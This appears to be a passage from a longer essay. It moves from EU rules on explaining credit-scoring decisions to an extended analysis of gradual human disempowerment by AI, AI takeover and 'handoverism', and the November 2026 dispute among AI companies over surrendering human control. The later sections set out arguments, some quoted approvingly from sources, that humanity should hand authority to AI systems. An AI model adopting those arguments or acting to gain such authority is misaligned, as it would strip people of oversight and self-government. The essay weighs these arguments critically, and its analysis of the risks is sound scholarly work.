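The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act contains a separate right in Article 86, the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most kinds of high-risk AI system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes. Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help people whom the GDPR misses. For example, a bank may owe an explanation when a clerk reads a score and then refuses a loan.

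Article 86 has no practical effect yet. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but amendments published in July (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The amendments did not change Article 86. But the Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to member states about the proposed delay, explained that until the classification rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and nobody is subject to the duty.

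Under the amended Act, the rules for high-risk systems apply to a private company's existing system only if its design changes significantly after the new date. A lender that keeps using a scoring system from 2026 may therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028, although the GDPR could still require one.

Borrowers also have newer rights under the EU's second Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). According to Mondaq's summary, when a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, state their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply to credit agreements, which may not include an ordinary monthly phone contract but may include an agreement to pay for a handset in instalments.

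| Law | Main use for someone like CK | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Explanation of a fully automated decision, and a chance to contest it | The Court's 2025 ruling sets out what the explanation must contain |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of an AI system's role, even if a person took the decision | No practical effect for credit scoring before 2 December 2027 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation and review of an automated credit assessment | Member states have had to apply it since 20 November |

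### Many justified refusals

Forst's right to justification gives CK a strong position against a single decision. The companies owe her an explanation of what decided her case and a defence of the factors they used, and she should be able to put her objections to someone who can change the result. The right does not entitle her to the contract, so the operator may still turn her down if the score is accurate and its factors are defensible.

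The right to justification is less useful when the harm comes from many decisions together. Suppose a credit score wrongly rejects 5% of the people who would repay. If lenders used separate methods with this error rate, and their mistakes were independent, two lenders would both reject the same good payer only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and ten would almost never all do so. But if all ten use the same score and threshold, 5% of good payers cannot borrow from any of them. Each lender can defend using the score, perhaps because it makes fewer mistakes than the lender's own staff did. A letter explaining one refusal would not reveal that all ten lenders reject the same people.

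Forst's right can still apply here, since the excluded borrowers can ask legislators to justify a market in which one score decides who can borrow. Legislators could require lenders to consider other evidence, such as rent receipts. The borrowers would first have to discover that they share a problem, which requires statistics from many lenders. The explanation the Court awarded CK covers only her own data and how the agency used them.

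The right to justification is even harder to apply when the scores behind the refusals are accurate. Lenders may cut back in a poor district because many borrowers there default. Local businesses then close for lack of credit, more residents lose their jobs and default, and the next year's scores are lower but just as accurate. A legislature could break the cycle by guaranteeing loans in the district. To defend the expense, it would need a view about what the rest of the country owes the district's residents, and reviewing their applications one by one would not provide that view.

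## Judging whether gradual human disempowerment by AI is a harm

A legislature may guarantee loans in a poor district because the residents vote, or because it hopes they will find work and pay taxes. If AI systems did most of the work and the government got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, the residents would still have their votes but little else to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that nearly everyone could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in a similar way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

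### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The argument has six steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, buying and protesting. They also serve people because they cannot run without workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI can increasingly replace people in all these roles.
3. Competition rewards whoever makes the replacement. A company that keeps its staff loses customers to cheaper rivals, and a country that relies on human analysts may fall behind militarily.
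4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less to withhold.
5. When people lose influence over one institution, they find it harder to keep their influence over the others.
6. By the time people want to reverse the change, they may no longer have the means.

The state is the clearest case. Governments have depended on citizens for taxes, and on police and soldiers who could refuse an order. A country that needs educated workers and a willing army has reason to provide schools and political rights. Kulveit and colleagues contrast such countries with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. AI could put many other countries in the same position. Taxes on AI companies would replace taxes on wages, and automated surveillance and weapons would replace officers who might side with protesters.

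Cultural ideas and habits have needed people to hold them and pass them on. A sect that told all its members to starve themselves would soon die out. This limit was always loose, since many harmful beliefs have lasted for centuries, but it kept the worst ones from surviving. An ideology that AI systems wrote and spread could continue after the people it harmed had died.

People influence what companies make by earning wages and spending them. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise, then collapse before machines have taken over every human task.

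Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose wages collapse and the state supports everyone from a tax on AI companies. People can buy food again, but they now depend for money on a state that once relied on their taxes. If they also ask the state to restrict AI-made propaganda, they give it control over what they read.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people have less say but may live well, with less crime and better public services. Under absolute disempowerment, they cannot secure even basic freedoms or necessities. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, because keeping people alive takes resources that institutions might put to other uses.

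### Where the argument describes and where it judges

Most of the argument is descriptive or predictive, so evidence could count against it. Researchers could track what share of national income goes to labour, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures like these.

Some evidence suggests that the process is slow. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball said that people who expect AI to sideline humans would probably have predicted much more joblessness by now, given what current systems can do. This is evidence against a fast version of the thesis, but weaker evidence against a version in which wages rise before they collapse. Defenders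 of that second version should say when they expect wages to start falling, because otherwise no labour statistics could refute it.

Kulveit and colleagues make value judgements when they use words such as "misaligned". In a footnote, they decline to judge whether present institutions are ethical or just, and they say that a future in which AI companions fill many human roles is "not obviously bad in and of itself". But they measure institutions variously against human preferences, interests, welfare and flourishing, which can conflict. If AI systems changed what people wanted, institutions could satisfy everyone's preferences while people's lives got worse. They admit that culture shapes preferences, and answer that we can still ask how a culture affects welfare. Welfare is a reasonable baseline, but choosing it is a value judgement, and someone who thinks people should decide for themselves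 what is good for them could reject it.

They also compare people in an AI-run economy with cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. But such farms horrify readers mostly because of the confinement and slaughter. Few people think a well-kept dog is wronged by having no say in household decisions. The comparison doesn't settle whether adults who lived comfortably but had no say would be wronged.

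### Could people lose influence and still do well?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be a good thing. He compares humanity with the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the industrial revolution. Few people regret this, because individual aristocrats were not necessarily worse off and most other people gained. Similarly, AI systems and people could both gain from trade. Barnett adds that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, in which case their gains count too.

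Arithmetic supports his distinction between relative and absolute loss. Suppose people own 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems own 1%. Both reinvest everything, and people's wealth grows by 5% a year while the AI systems' wealth grows by 10%. The AI systems overtake after about 99 years, but by then people own about 125 times as much as they did at the start. Whether they are better off depends on prices. If AI systems had bid up the price of land to 200 times its original level, people could afford less land than before.

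The comparison with the aristocracy is weakest in explaining what would protect people who lose power. Aristocrats kept their estates under laws that other property owners also wanted. Barnett replies that people could live off their assets, as retirees do, and that the law already protects each individual from a far stronger majority. But retirees live among workers who expect to retire, whereas AI systems would need some other reason to respect human property. Aristocrats also lost privileges they should never have had, whereas an equal vote is not a privilege over anyone, so taking it away needs a different defence.

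*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, questions the economic mechanism. It accepts that human wages may disappear, but argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them. Suppose AI systems earn 600 of every 1,000 units of income and people earn 400. A 50% tax on the AI systems' earnings, paid out to people, leaves people with 700. People with money would also decide which films and songs sell, so they would keep some control of culture.

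The notes conclude that power is more likely to concentrate in a few people than to slip away from everyone. If AI systems do what they are meant to, it is hard to see why presidents and company heads would let themselves lose control, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. The notes' guess is that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

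This is a strong reply to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it doesn't reassure people who own nothing. The tax also works only if the state is still accountable to people, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. If a few owners and officials kept control, power would have holders, and everyone else could at least name whom to oppose.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while hospitals still needed nurses and power stations still needed engineers, those workers would keep some leverage.

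A sceptic can also object that institutions never served people well. Robodebt pursued people who voted and paid taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and culture. But their thesis requires only that people get better treatment when institutions need them. The evidence for that is mixed. Many oil-rich autocracies fit the pattern, but Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, and many countries pay generous pensions to people who will never work again. Votes and sympathy can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs, although pensioners also have working children who vote. The sceptic is still right that an AI-run state should be compared with governments as they are, including the ones that ran schemes like Robodebt.

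### What exactly people would lose

A critic who says that AI will disempower people could mean several things. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three:

- **Domination** means that someone has illegitimate power over a person. A basketball coach who sets the training with the team's consent, and for its benefit, has power over the players but does not dominate them.
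- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the ability to build a good life, for instance because they cannot get food or form friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales wrote about AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinctions are just as useful for a gradual loss of power. He mostly leaves open whether these losses are bad, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control.

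In one of his scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. Nobody is incapacitated, but humanity is disenfranchised because it has no say in most of what happens. Barnett's aristocrats were in a somewhat similar position, since they lost much of their say in government but could still live well. His argument therefore answers the fear of incapacitation better than the fear of disenfranchisement.

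Bales also shows that if AI systems gain power, it does not follow that people will probably lose it. That inference assumes that whenever one side gains power, another loses it. This is true of domination, which requires someone to be dominated, but not of the ability to do things. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains money and influence, while patients gain years of life. To show that people will lose abilities as AI systems gain them, a critic has to describe how this would happen, for example through AI companies buying up land that people need for food.

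The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's view of domination to AI. On this view, AI systems that could control people without regard for their interests would dominate them even if the systems never used that power. Bales thinks highly capable AI systems would be fairly likely to have such power if they controlled armies and economies. People could then be dominated for decades without noticing any difference in their lives.

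### Four imagined futures

To compare the standards, suppose that a country ends up in one of these situations:

- **Rich without influence.** Every resident has a large income and excellent medical care. AI systems set the laws and budgets, and nobody can change them. Many residents would like a say.
- **Revocable delegation.** Citizens vote to let AI systems set tax rates and hospital budgets. Every four years they vote on whether to continue, and officials are ready to take over.
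- **Shaped contentment.** Over two generations, AI companions and feeds have led people to find politics tedious. They are happy for AI systems to run everything, and could not take power back if they changed their minds.
- **Electoral defeat.** A farmers' party loses to a party of city voters, which cuts farm subsidies. The farmers can win the next election.

The welfare standard in the table measures only how well people's lives go. Taylor's test is whether something thwarts purposes that matter to people, perhaps with the help of an illusion. Foucault's standard is as little domination as possible, judged by how much room people have to resist and how easily they could reverse the power relation. The right to justification requires that everyone affected could accept the reasons given and has an equal part in making the rules.

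| Standard | Rich without influence | Revocable delegation | Shaped contentment | Electoral defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foucauldian description alone | No verdict: an account of how payments steer people does not say whether they should | No verdict: an account of how forecasts limit voters' choices sets no limit on them | No verdict: an account of how wants arose does not rank them | No verdict: an account of the winners' tactics favours neither side |
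| Welfare | No harm while lives go well | No harm if the systems make good decisions | No harm if welfare means satisfaction, but perhaps harm if it includes more | Depends on what farmers lose and others gain |
| Taylor | Harm to those who want a say | No harm to those whose purposes it serves | Harm only if an illusion hides a purpose that people still have | Harm to farmers who lose something that matters to them |
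| As little domination as possible | Harm: people can neither resist effectively nor reverse the relation | Little or none: people can take power back | Harm: there is no way back, and acceptance makes change less likely still | Little: the losers can resist and may govern next |
| Right to justification | Harm: people have no part in making the rules | No harm if everyone has an equal vote and can demand reasons | Harm: people had no real chance to question what they accept | No harm if farmers keep equal rights and the cuts pass the tests |

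"No verdict" does not mean that a future is harmless, since a description of power neither condemns nor excuses it.

The welfare standard gives a different result from the others in the case of the wealthy residents. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go has no grounds to object as long as the residents keep their income and medical care. Taylor's test depends on what the residents want, so under it a man who never cared to vote has lost nothing that matters to him. For Forst, the man's indifference does not settle the question, because justice requires more than a machine that supplies the goods people need.

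Both Foucault's standard and Forst's are hard to apply when it is unclear who the other party is. If a few owners control the AI systems, they dominate the residents. If nobody controls the systems, a critic has to treat the systems as a party to the relation, which Lazar would allow in some cases. Under the right to justification, people today can demand reasons from ministers and company directors who decide to automate something. Later generations might find nobody to ask, so the right is most useful before disempowerment has happened.

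Revocable delegation to AI is acceptable only if people can revoke it in practice. Suppose the law lets voters end the arrangement, but no official has drawn up a hospital budget for fifteen years, and economists expect ending it to cut incomes by 40%. Most voters would feel they had no choice. The country's people could end up rich but without influence, though nobody had voted for that. A government could guard against this by having officials run one region's budget without AI for a few months each year and publishing the results.

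Shaped contentment is the hardest case because, as with Nadia, Taylor's test gives no grounds for objection if people are under no illusion and nothing thwarts their purposes. A critic could compare the older generation's present wants with their earlier ones, but people born later never wanted anything else. A critic could also condemn this future by a welfare standard that counts knowledge or achievement as good for people whatever they want, but that would mean overruling everyone who lives in it. Forst can object without saying how they ought to live. He would argue that people who have never had a chance to question an arrangement have not justified it by accepting it. This argument will not persuade a reader who thinks that only unhappiness matters, because lacking that chance does not make these people unhappy.

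The farmers' defeat shows why losing influence cannot be a harm in itself, because somebody loses influence at every election. A farmer who has to sell the family farm has lost something that matters to her, whether or not there is another election. Taylor's test counts her loss but does not distinguish it from oppression. Foucault's and Forst's standards do, because they take into account that she can campaign, vote and perhaps win.

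### Harm in itself and the risk of later harm

A critic of the rich country might object that the residents have no say now, or that without a say they may lose their income later. We can separate these complaints by imagining that someone could guarantee the income forever. If the critic still objects, the complaint is about the lack of a say itself.

The complaint about risk can persuade even someone who cares only about welfare, because the power to reverse a decision is a kind of insurance. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the institutions stop supporting people. If nobody can repair this, the chance of a lasting failure within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If people kept enough power to repair nine failures in ten as they occurred, the yearly chance of a lasting failure would be 0.1%, and the chance over 50 years would be about 5%.

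But the argument from risk can also favour AI. If human governments had a 2% chance each year of starting a war from which nobody recovered, a wealth-preserving AI government with a 1% chance of failure would be safer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and warns that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so an argument from risk needs evidence about how AI systems and human governments fail.

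Whatever these probabilities are, even a reader who thinks extinction very unlikely can object to a comfortable future in which nobody has a say. But this objection needs a defence of self-government as valuable apart from its results. Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from risk, since their worst outcomes are poverty, repression and extinction. A reader can share their alarm without believing that self-government matters for its own sake.

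### Can people agree to give up power for good?

Suppose the citizens of the country with revocable delegation hold another referendum, and 70% vote to make the arrangement permanent. Consent often removes a complaint, as when a patient agrees to an operation, but the patient consents only for himself. The 30% who voted against permanence have not consented. The losers of an ordinary election have reason to accept the result partly because they can try again, and a permanent decision removes that reason.

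The vote also binds people who are not yet born, so after a century everyone would live under an arrangement that no living person had chosen. Even the 70% may come to regret it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his freedom in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide for himself.

A supporter of permanent delegation can reply that governments already make some choices that later generations cannot undo, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir. Refusing to delegate might also be irreversible, if only an AI system with lasting authority could prevent a war that would kill everyone. Preventing such a war may justify delegation as the lesser evil, but the loss of self-government would still be a harm that people had accepted to survive.

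The standards treat consent differently. On a welfare standard, a vote is only evidence of what people think will be good for them. On Taylor's test, those who voted in favour without illusions have no complaint as long as they keep the same purposes. By Foucault's standard, a permanent arrangement remains close to domination even if people consented to it, because consent does not make it reversible. Under the right to justification, the dissenters and later generations can object that the voters used a power to decide and denied that power to everyone after them.

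Real proposals also raise the question of what people would be consenting to. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) discusses "handoverism", the idea that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggests that once we are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, we might ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and adds that the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public. If so, a fair vote today would probably reject it.

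People who accept disempowerment only because they see no alternative have not consented to it. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that permanent disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Ball said in his lecture that many people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, even if they do not think it is good. He rejects it, and the essay version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), presents this as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. People who treat the outcome as inevitable may help bring it about, which is what Freyenhagen calls an effect of domination.

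### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued about these questions in public in late November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to driving, which they say people should do much less if automated cars prove safer.

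Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by criteria derived from human values. But he also said people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

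Executives at rival companies took the opposite side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei responded on the day the article appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency"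 to position themselves while changing little about what they were building. Axios stood by its report.

Observers disagreed about the reply. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. Williams did not believe the denial, citing Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Axios's sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many Anthropic employees hold the view it described.

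Amodei, Wang and Altman all reject government by AI, at least in public. Amodei's distinction is sound for any single task. A passenger who lets a car drive still chooses the destination, and a legislature can still ban the car. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when such tasks add up. A finance ministry might let AI systems check tax returns, then forecast revenue, then draft the budget. Each step would be a single task, but after the last one the minister might only be able to sign the budget. This problem applies equally to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, because all three build systems that can take over such work.

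On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz doubts that any company has a stable plan for keeping people in charge. He thinks every alternative to a handover that he knows of is worse or likely to collapse, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, a company could sincerely oppose a handover and still bring one about. The important vote would then be on whether to build such systems, because a later referendum on handing over power might make no difference.
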